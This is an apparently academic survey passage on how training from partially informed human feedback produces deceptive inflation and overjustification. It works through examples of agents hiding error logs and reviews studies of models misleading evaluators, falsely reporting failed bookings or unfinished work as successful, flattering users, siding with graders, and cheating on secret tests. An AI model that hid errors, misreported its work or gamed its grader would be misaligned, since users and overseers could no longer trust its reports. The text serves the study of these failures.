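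- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher apparent value.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy and a lower true value.

Deceptive inflation occurs whenever a policy creates false beliefs that raise its score, even if there is no intention to deceive. Overjustification is less obviously bad, because it gives the evaluator a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could cover last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the adviser better informed, but there would be no time to discuss what to do next.

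Their main theorem assumes that a given trajectory always produces the same recording. Let $\pi^*$ be a truly optimal policy that does not have the highest apparent value, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be a policy that has the highest apparent value but is not truly optimal. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof is short. The evaluator can't score the same trajectory both too high and too low, so $E^+(\xi) - E^-(\xi) = G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) - G(\xi)$. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

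$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

Since $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ and is worse, the right-hand side is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. The left-hand side must be larger too, so

$$\big[\overline{E}^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \overline{E}^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\overline{E}^-(\pi^*) - \overline{E}^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] > 0,$$

and at least one bracket is positive. Either overestimation has gone up, which is deceptive inflation because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ also looks better, or underestimation has gone down, which is overjustification because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is also worse. The hovering hand does both. Compared with a real attempt, it raises average overestimation from 0 to 0.8 and lowers average underestimation from 0.12 to 0.

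This argument applies to any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse, so it also covers a learner that improves its policy's apparent value without maximizing it. The theorem needs deterministic recordings only to guarantee that the learner infers $G_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose a faulty camera makes one trajectory look 6 points better than another half the time and equally good the rest of the time. The average gap is 3, but the evaluator prefers the first trajectory in about 75% of comparisons, and a learner that applies the Boltzmann formula to that figure infers a gap of only 1.1.

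The theorem does not imply that the chosen policy always looks better than it is. Lang and colleagues give an example in which the best action looks identical to a disastrous one. Evaluators mark both down, so the learner settles for a third action that is better than it looks. In another example, the policy's score depends partly on luck, and the learner gives up reward to hide a bad start it did not cause or to reveal a good one.

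### Hiding error messages

Lang and colleagues analyze a case in which an AI agent installs software and the user sees only a log. The agent has installed the drivers for a graphics chip and must decide what to do about CUDA, a package that lets other programs compute on the chip. It can stop there, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Both installation methods log a successful installation.

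Installing both packages has a return of 11, and stopping after the drivers has a return of 1. A failed CUDA installation has a return of −4 if the error is in the log and $-4 - r$ if it is hidden, where $r \ge 0$ is how much the user minds the concealment.

A log that mentions the drivers but not CUDA has two possible explanations: the agent stopped, or it failed and hid the error. Let $h$ be the user's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure. They then value a silent log at

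$$h(-4 - r) + (1 - h) \times 1 = 1 - h(5 + r).$$

Hiding errors makes a difference only when the installation fails, so it pays as long as a silent log looks better than a logged failure:

$$1 - h(5+r) > -4, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad h < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$, hiding is advantageous until the user is 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. This threshold falls to 50% when $r = 5$ and 20% when $r = 20$, because a larger $r$ means the user minds concealment more. The threshold doesn't depend on the chance that the installation succeeds.

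The table gives the value of each policy when $r = 1$ and CUDA installs successfully half the time.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, ordinary RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors. Hiding them looks 1 point better to the user than logging them, but is actually half a point worse. This is deceptive inflation, because the user overestimates the agent by 1.5 points on average. At 90% suspicion, RLHF trains the agent to log its errors, which is the best policy.

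Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by training reward models on a simulated user's choices for many combinations of $h$ and $r$. The agent switched from hiding to logging exactly where the formula predicts. The simulated user followed the model's assumptions perfectly, so this result confirms the algebra but doesn't show how real users or language models behave.

### When suspicion does the harm

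High suspicion gives the right result here only because the installation is worth trying. Suppose instead that it succeeds 10% of the time. Trying with normal logging is then worth $0.1 \times 11 - 0.9 \times 4 = -2.5$, so the agent should stop after the drivers and collect its return of 1. But stopping leaves the same silent log as a hidden failure. To a user with 90% suspicion, stopping looks worth −4.4, which is worse than a logged attempt at −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail, because the log will then show the user that the agent isn't hiding a failure. This is overjustification, because the average underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 while the user loses 3.5 points of true value.

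A more trusting user doesn't get the right policy either. At 50% suspicion, stopping looks worth −2 and a hidden attempt looks worth −0.7. A hidden attempt looks better than stopping at every level of suspicion, because it leaves the same log as stopping if it fails, and the log shows the success if it succeeds. Ordinary RLHF therefore can't teach the agent to stop when the chance of success is above zero but below one third.

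In the second example, silence in the log has the opposite meaning. The agent has installed the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the installer logs only errors, so a successful installation is silent. The agent can instead turn on verbose logging, which records a success in a long printout that the user would rather not see. Compared with stopping after Python, a silent success is worth 5, a failure −1, and a success with verbose logging $5 - r$. The user's trust, $t$, is the probability they give to NumPy being installed when the log doesn't mention it. The table again uses $r = 1$ and a 50% chance of success.

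| What the agent does after installing Python | True value | Apparent value at 10% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Tries NumPy with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Tries NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A distrustful user gets verbose logs, at a cost of half a point. The agent is paying to prove something that the user would have been happier to take on faith. A trusting user fares worse, because the agent stops after Python and gets the credit for installing NumPy as well. If $p$ is the chance of success, the agent switches from verbose logging to stopping when trust rises above

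$$t = \frac{p(6 - r) - 1}{5},$$

which is 30% here. The best policy, trying NumPy with default logging, never wins. When the installation succeeds, it leaves the same log as stopping, and when it fails, the user sees an error.

In simulations of this example, the agent's behaviour matched the formula in all but four cases, where it chose verbose logging although the formula predicted that it would stop. These exceptions probably arise because the reward model scores each state and adds up the scores. To account for the user's high opinion of a silent log, it has to give a high score to having Python installed. That also raises the score of runs in which Python was installed and NumPy then visibly failed, so trying NumPy is less risky under the learned reward than in the user's view.

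### Training without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons. The false beliefs get in anyway, because they are in the comparisons. The best-known such method comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). It starts from the usual form of RLHF for language models, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty, the best policy for answering a prompt $x$ is

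$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is now the reward for answer $y$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \kappa \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + C(x).$$

The term $C(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when an evaluator compares two answers. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining terms into the Boltzmann formula, which then predicts the evaluator's choice from the policy alone. DPO adjusts the policy until the predictions fit the choices. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has made that answer.

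A language model that fails to install CUDA can either report the failure or leave it out. At first it reports 90% of its failures. A user with 50% suspicion values silence at −2 and a reported failure at −4. With $\kappa = 1$, DPO multiplies the odds of silence by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the model then leaves out 45% of its failures. If the user could see everything, they would value silence at −5, and the model would leave out only 4%.

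At about the same time, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) developed a method similar to DPO for tasks with many steps in *Inverse Preference Learning*. With only one step, it reduces to DPO. They proved that, given a suitable reinforcement learning algorithm, their method converges to the best policy for the reward that best fits the comparisons, apart from a term that keeps the reward smooth. Lang and colleagues point out that if evaluators see only part of what happened, that reward reproduces the observation return. DPO's penalty keeps the policy from fully maximising apparent value. Even so, the model in the CUDA example looks better after training but is worse, so by the two-policy argument it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

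False beliefs about the world at large can enter the learned reward in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues want to prevent a language model from endorsing a misconception in half its answers just because half of people hold it. Comparisons can't prevent this if the evaluators who make them hold the misconception too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces language models' tendency to agree with users to a similar source. Raters favour answers that affirm a user's view, so the learned reward comes to favour agreement. The paper also proves under what conditions further training strengthens this tendency.

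### An evaluator who knows the policy

There is one kind of evaluator whom no policy can fool on average. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent value equals true value if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the recordings, knows the real dynamics and updates by Bayes' rule. The evaluator's belief after seeing $o$ is then the true probability $P^\pi(\xi \mid o)$, and

$$\sum_o P^\pi(o)\, P^\pi(\xi \mid o) = P^\pi(\xi).$$

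The evaluator may misjudge particular runs, but their beliefs match what the policy does when averaged over all the recordings it produces. Someone who saw no recordings could give correct feedback by calculating the policy's expected return.

In the NumPy example, this evaluator values a silent log at 0 if the agent always stops after Python and at 5 if it always tries NumPy with default logging. Its estimates for the three policies then match their true values (0, 2 and 1.5), so the best policy scores highest. No fixed level of trust could produce these estimates, because the evaluator has to value the same log differently under different policies.

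Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, and they are also easy to lose during training. Suppose the agent tries NumPy with default logging in 98% of runs and stops in the other 2%. About 96% of silent logs then come from successful installations, so an evaluator who knows the policy is correct to value a silent log at 4.8. A reward model fitted to this evaluator's choices will assign 4.8 to stopping and 1.9 to trying NumPy. If the agent trains against that reward model, it will learn to stop every time. The evaluator's belief that most silent logs come from successful installations was correct for the old policy but is false for the new one.

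In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study a person and an AI assistant who work together towards the same goals, although only the person knows exactly what those goals are. Even when the assistant changes its policy between rounds, the person can still form accurate probabilities if they know the game's dynamics, the assistant's first policy and the rule by which the policy changes. This holds even if the assistant blocks some of what the person would have seen. The person becomes less certain but not systematically wrong, which is why Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception.

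They also prove that an assistant whose goals exactly match the person's should sometimes hide information. It might do so because its choice of what to hide sends a useful signal, or because the person makes more mistakes when given all the details. Neither reason can arise in Lang and colleagues' model, where evaluators only judge what they have seen and never have to act on it.

### What the model leaves out

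Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator works out the average return of everything that might have happened, then makes Boltzmann-rational choices. They accept that real people don't do this, and consider the assumption optimistic because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. The model also has only one evaluator, whose goals never change. The theorem describes the learner's behavior after unlimited comparisons and perfect training, so it does not predict how soon an agent with limited experience would discover a trick such as hiding errors.

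The evaluator's beliefs in this model are also implausibly detailed. Someone reading an installation log is more likely to ask whether the package works and whether anything else broke than to assign a probability to every possible state of the computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) generalises the model so that evaluators form beliefs about a trajectory's features and value the trajectory by adding up the rewards for each feature. In both models, a learner that takes the evaluators' beliefs into account has to know what those beliefs are, and even then the evaluators' choices may not determine a single return function.

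Another simplification is that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, whereas agents can also write their own accounts of what they did. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. Coding agents already give users misleading accounts like this, whether or not human feedback is the cause. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) examined agents' final reports on long programming projects and found that in 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step complete without naming any failing check or missing requirement. Of all the steps reported this way, 57% had failed, compared with 65% of steps overall, so a user who read only the report would have learned very little about whether the work was done.

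## Whether language models learn to look right instead of being right

Lang and colleagues' theorem predicts that training on the judgements of evaluators who see only part of what happened can produce a policy that looks better to those evaluators but is worse. Several experiments on language models since 2024 seem to support this. However, belief mismatch is only one of three reasons a model can learn to look good.

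Suppose a model is asked to book a flight and the booking fails. If the user can't see the failure, the model can report success and get a thumbs-up from an *evaluator with a false belief*. If the user enjoys compliments, the model can admit the failure, praise the choice of destination and get a thumbs-up from an *evaluator who likes flattery*. If a program awards a point for every reply that contains the word "confirmed", the model can use the word and exploit a *faulty automatic grader*. Showing the user the error message would keep the lie from working. It wouldn't change the other two cases, because the user who likes flattery already knows about the error and the program checks only for the word.

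The causes can combine. A reward model fitted to misled people's judgements is an automatic grader that reproduces their false beliefs. Someone with a misconception may reward an answer that repeats it because they think the answer is correct, because they like being agreed with, or both.

There is less direct evidence about false beliefs than the number of studies suggests. One experiment measured false beliefs in real people, but those people judged the model only after training. Another trained a model on feedback from users who could not see a failure, but other language models simulated the users.

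### Persuading people of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They chose two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 3,700 words, then argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. A program counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for its puzzle, an average of 34 tests.

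The two models had about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then. Wen and colleagues trained them against three automatic graders. For reading, a specific grader imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the grader awarded a point if the program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers modelled this rule on real evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators.

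People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, and the judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and grader used in training | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
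|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific grader | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general grader | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. After the model was trained with the specific grader, readers did worse than chance at judging its answers.

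These figures can be put in the terms of Lang and colleagues' theorem. Let a correct answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and let approval count as a score of 1. Average overestimation $\overline{E}^+$ is then the share of all answers that people wrongly approved, and average underestimation $\overline{E}^-$ is the share they wrongly rejected. If correctness in the programming task had not changed at all, then in percentage points

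$$\Delta\overline{E}^+ - \Delta\overline{E}^- = 14.3, \qquad \Delta\overline{E}^+ + \Delta\overline{E}^- = 14.4.$$

Overestimation therefore rose by about 14 points, while underestimation did not change. By the same calculation, overestimation rose by about 11 and 8 points for the two reading graders. In all three cases people approved more and overrated more, which meets the definition of deceptive inflation.

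The trained reading model invented more plausible quotations and statistics, and argued consistently for wrong answers, while the original model had sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3% of them, but its mistake was easy to find.

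The evaluators had false beliefs about what the passages supported and what the programs did, but their judgments were not used in training. The models learned from faulty automatic graders, and the tricks that worked on the graders also worked on people. As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and people accepted their wrong answers much less often than those of the models trained on the faulty graders. In this study, then, the evaluators' false beliefs resulted from training with graders that missed some of the same errors that people miss.

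Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes after training, but the sample is small and the result only just reached statistical significance ($p = 0.049$). The evidence from readers is stronger. Error rates rose for 71% of them with the specific grader and 76% with the general one ($p = 0.003$ for both).

Time pressure is harder to dismiss. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of that length, so a three-minute limit forces them to rely on the model's argument. Because the limit was the same before and after training, it can't explain the increase by itself, but the increase might have been smaller if people had had time to check. Wen and colleagues reply that people who rate chatbots online often spend only about a minute.

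### A grader that never saw the passage

A more damaging objection is that bugs in the training may explain much of the result, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* According to their review of the code, the graders for the reading task scored arguments without access to the passage, so they could not check whether quotations were real. The model in training saw only the first few hundred words of the passage. In about 88% of cases this was too little to settle the question, so the model could do little except guess and argue well. For the programming task, the training code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged it to write dense code.

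Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general grader. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave the whole passage to both the model and the grader, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose during training from under 50% to about 70%. When they withheld the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the grader's score went up. They did not repeat the study with people, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

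Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the passage from the grader to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that popular training software often cuts off long inputs. If so, the grader was much like Lang and colleagues' evaluators, who cannot see what matters. The experiment then shows what training can do when nobody checks the evidence, and the repair shows that a grader with access to the evidence can reward the truth instead. Neither result measures how often developers train models on work that their graders cannot check. The two groups agree that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

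### A failed booking that the user cannot see

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came closer to testing the theorem's mechanism. They trained Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, the booking tool returns an error, and the user sees only the assistant's messages. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

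This closely resembles the agent that hides error messages from an installation log. The user can't see the failure, believes the assistant, and rates it based on that belief, which trains the assistant to lie again.

The assistant's behavior in the other tasks mostly had different causes. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted approval for it. In political conversations, it learned to agree with users however extreme their views. The cause in both cases was flattery, since the users could read everything the assistant said and liked it. Another task is harder to classify. The assistant left out the risks of something the user was considering, such as smoking, and the user tried it, enjoyed it and gave a good rating before any harm appeared.

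The study is probably best known for finding that when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise these vulnerable users and behaved well with everyone else. That result comes from the therapy task, so it concerns flattery. Williams and colleagues point out that a hidden tool call affects all users equally, so the booking assistant had no need to target particular users.

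They also tried having another language model filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from claiming success, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising.

One limitation is that no real users took part. The simulation shows that training will teach a model to lie if users reward the lie, but not how many real users would reward it. This may matter less for the booking task than for the others, because the booking result assumes only that people who can't see a failure are happier when told of success. A more serious limitation is that conversations lasted only two turns. A real traveller would discover the truth by the time they reached the airport, and might then change the rating. Wen and colleagues found that real people can be misled too, though by answers they could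 in principle have checked. Similar behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models of different sizes, up to 27 billion parameters.

In another 2024 experiment, Carson Denison and co-workers trained a model on a series of tasks, from flattery to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished, to find out whether it would go on to tamper with its own reward. The altered checklist would have misled someone who relied on it, but the rewards came from rules that the experimenters had made exploitable, so the cause of the behavior was a faulty automatic grader rather than a person's false belief. Williams and colleagues note that reward tampering was very rare even after this carefully designed training.

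A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, an increase of 48%. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. Unverified claims may win good ratings by creating false beliefs, while empty rhetoric may simply please the rater. The study counted the misleading language but didn't measure the beliefs it produced, so it can't separate these two effects.

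### Measuring what a listener comes to believe

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, tried to measure beliefs. In one of their tasks, a seller wants a buyer to come and view a house. The seller knows the truth about five features, such as whether there is a garage, and the buyer asks about them. Language models play both parts. Another model reads the conversation and estimates what the buyer believes about each feature, once before the seller has said anything and again at the end.

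If $\phi_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is present and 0 when it isn't, and $b_i$ is the buyer's belief about it, the *belief misalignment* after $n$ messages from the seller is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i \big|\phi_i - b_i^{\text{after}}\big| - \sum_i \big|\phi_i - b_i^{\text{before}}\big|\right).$$

Suppose the buyer starts out 50% sure that there is a garage and is 90% sure two messages later. If there is no garage and nothing else has changed, the score is $(0.9 - 0.5)/2 = 0.2$. If there is a garage, the score is −0.2, because the seller has brought the buyer closer to the truth. The measure detects true statements that mislead, which a count of false statements would miss. It does not detect silence that leaves a false belief in place, so a seller who says nothing to a buyer who wrongly believes there is a garage scores zero.

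Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with how far the listener's beliefs had moved in any direction, and 0.67 with the share of messages that a judge model called deceptive.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. The table shows average belief misalignment for two sizes of Llama 3.1, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. None of the models was told to deceive.

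| Task | 8B, base | 8B, tuned | 70B, base | 70B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house viewing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Giving nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Asking for a donation | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining over items | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The original scale has zero in the middle. If the rescaling was linear, a listener who scores 0.5 is no better or worse informed than before, and one who scores below 0.5 has learned something true on balance. In that case, the larger base model left house buyers better informed, and its tuned version left them worse informed.

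The paper's summary figures are more alarming, with deception in 26% of turns by default and an average rate of 43% for models trained with RLHF. The 26% matches the average share of messages that the judge model called deceptive, so it doesn't measure what listeners believed. For these two models, tuning clearly increased belief misalignment only in the house sale. In the other tasks, misalignment fell or, in one case, stayed the same. The increase is still worrying, since selling is the task where a false belief helps the speaker most.

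The comparison is weak evidence about cause, though. The listener's false beliefs came from the conversation, and no misled listener had supplied the feedback used to tune these models, whose tuning also included more than RLHF. The study does offer a way to tell when an evaluator has been misled, if someone knows the facts. Abdulhai and colleagues used it to train a smaller Llama model, with belief misalignment as a penalty. Its misalignment score in the house sale was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary tuned version, but its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

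### Siding with the grader

These studies all concern what evaluators or listeners believe, but a model may also form beliefs about its grader and act on them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves the same as one that aims to do what they want.

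Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model aims for what its grader rewards or what its developer wants by making the two conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then did a programming exercise in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can finish only by breaking the promise.

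A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had read that the grader rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, had similar results. Højmark and colleagues also invented conflicts over harmless programming style choices. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

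In this experiment, the beliefs belong to the model and the grader is a program. No person has a false belief, so the study is not direct evidence of belief mismatch, but it does suggest how belief mismatch could become more harmful. Lang and colleagues' theorem concerns policies that training has already selected for high apparent value. But a reward-seeking model that learned that its evaluators could not see an error log might start hiding errors immediately, even if it had never been rewarded for hiding one.

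The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Reading thousands of false documents may also change a model in other ways. But the early and late versions read the same documents, so biases in the documents can't easily explain why the gap between the copies grew from 16 points to 78. The method also gave the expected result on models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one such model, the effect of the documents on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points, averaged over the grader's conflicts with the other three authorities. In another, it rose from 2 to 15.

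The problem persists in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The model hid code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. As with o3, the cheating was aimed at an automatic grader.

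## When a preference depends on what the evaluator expects to happen next

An evaluator who sees everything in a clip can still be wrong about what happens next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. The first ends with the car heading straight for the wall. In the second, the car scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. Most people would probably prefer the second clip, even though it shows the only damage, because they expect a crash after the first ends. That expectation depends on beliefs about cars in general and about how this car is driven, and either can be false.

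Christiano and colleagues' method explains each choice between clips by the rewards inside them and leaves out what the person expects to happen next, even though the clips last only a second or two. Yet on some tasks, policies trained on real people's choices did better than policies trained on the task's true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that people may provide a better-shaped reward, one that gives credit for progress before the agent reaches the goal. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, take this as a sign that people's choices also reflect the rewards they expect later.

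### Three ways to score a clip

Suppose a clip passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, with action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Each of three models of the evaluator computes a score for the clip, then applies the Boltzmann formula to the difference between two clips' scores.

| Model | Score of a clip | Beliefs it attributes to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t)$ | None that affect the choice |
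| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big]$ | Correct beliefs about the dynamics and the best policy |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$ | Any beliefs about what follows the clip |

*Partial return*, the model Christiano and colleagues used, adds up only the rewards within the clip, so it ranks the car that is about to crash higher.

Knox and colleagues proposed that preferences depend on regret, the negative of *cumulative advantage*. An action's advantage is $Q^* - V^*$, the value of the action minus the value of the state, both under the best possible policy. It is zero for the best available action and negative for any other. The model therefore scores decisions instead of results, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. This assumes that the evaluator can recognise good decisions, which Knox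 and colleagues accept is less realistic where people have less expertise.

Marklund and Van Roy's *bootstrapped return* model adds $V(s_T)$, the return the evaluator expects after the clip ends. The evaluator can base this expectation on any beliefs, true or false, about the dynamics and how the agent will behave.

People seem to look ahead. Knox and colleagues taught participants the rules of a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid, then collected 1,812 clip comparisons from 50 of them. Cumulative advantage predicted the choices better than partial return did. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects.

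This experiment cannot decide between cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return. Nothing in the game was random, and for a participant with correct beliefs the two scores then differ only by the value of the starting state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0).$$

If two clips start in the same place, both models predict the same choice. They come apart when the evaluator's beliefs are false.

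### The grid that doesn't wrap around

In Marklund and Van Roy's main example, an evaluator wants a robot on a grid to reach treasure quickly. The evaluator thinks the grid wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. In fact, the left edge is a dead end.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the grid is a row of eight squares with the treasure in square 8, and the robot loses 1 point for each step until it gets there. The robot starts in square 2. In clip A it moves one step left to square 1, and in clip B it moves two steps right to square 4. The treasure is seven steps from square 1, but an evaluator who believes in the shortcut thinks it is one step away. From square 4, the treasure is four steps away with or without the shortcut.

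| How the evaluator scores the clips | Clip A | Clip B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| Bootstrapped return, correct belief | −1 − 7 = −8 | −2 − 4 = −6 | 12% |
| Bootstrapped return, belief in the shortcut | −1 − 1 = −2 | −2 − 4 = −6 | 98% |

Now suppose a learner knows there is no shortcut and uses the advantage model, so it assumes the evaluator knows this too. From enough comparisons, it infers that the evaluator considers "left" the best action in square 1. In the real grid, that action leaves the robot where it is. The learner can explain the evaluator's opinion only with a reward for pushing against the left edge. One reward function that fits gives 0 for every push to the left in squares 1 to 3 and −2 for every step to the right. A robot that pursues this reward will push against the edge forever.

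A learner using the bootstrapped model fits $R$ and $V$ as two separate functions. Some comparisons tell it about $R$ alone. For example, the robot can go from square 2 directly to square 1, or it can go to square 3 first and then back. Both clips end in square 1, so $V$ cancels, and the evaluator prefers the direct route by 2 whatever they believe about the edge. The detour takes two extra steps, so each step costs 1. The evaluator also prefers clip A to clip B by 4, which gives

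$$\big[-1 + V(1)\big] - \big[-2 + V(4)\big] = 4, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V(1) - V(4) = 3.$$

With correct beliefs, the difference would be −3. The false belief is contained in $V$, which the learner can discard. The learner then plans with $R$ and the real dynamics, and sends the robot right.

### When the learner takes means for ends

A learner that assumes partial return attributes the effect of the evaluator's forecasts to the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that if evaluators choose by bootstrapped return and every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the learned reward is $V$ plus a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of $R$ and $V$.

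This can do great harm even if the evaluator's forecasts are perfect. For example, an agent might have to wait about 100 steps to reach a stepping stone. It loses 1 point for each step it stands on the stone, but from there it can move on to a goal worth 100 points, after which the wait begins again. Pursuing the goal earns an average of 0.97 points per step. If the learned reward gives the stone even 5 points for leading to the goal, staying on it appears to earn 5 points per step, against about 1 for moving on. The agent therefore stays and actually loses a point every step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any mixing of means and ends, however slight, has this effect when the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

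They trace a real case to the same cause. In a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and co-workers, an agent learned the game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem gives conditions under which clip comparisons reveal the evaluator's goals despite false beliefs. It has two axioms:

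1. Some reward function expresses the evaluator's preferences between whole futures, including uncertain ones.
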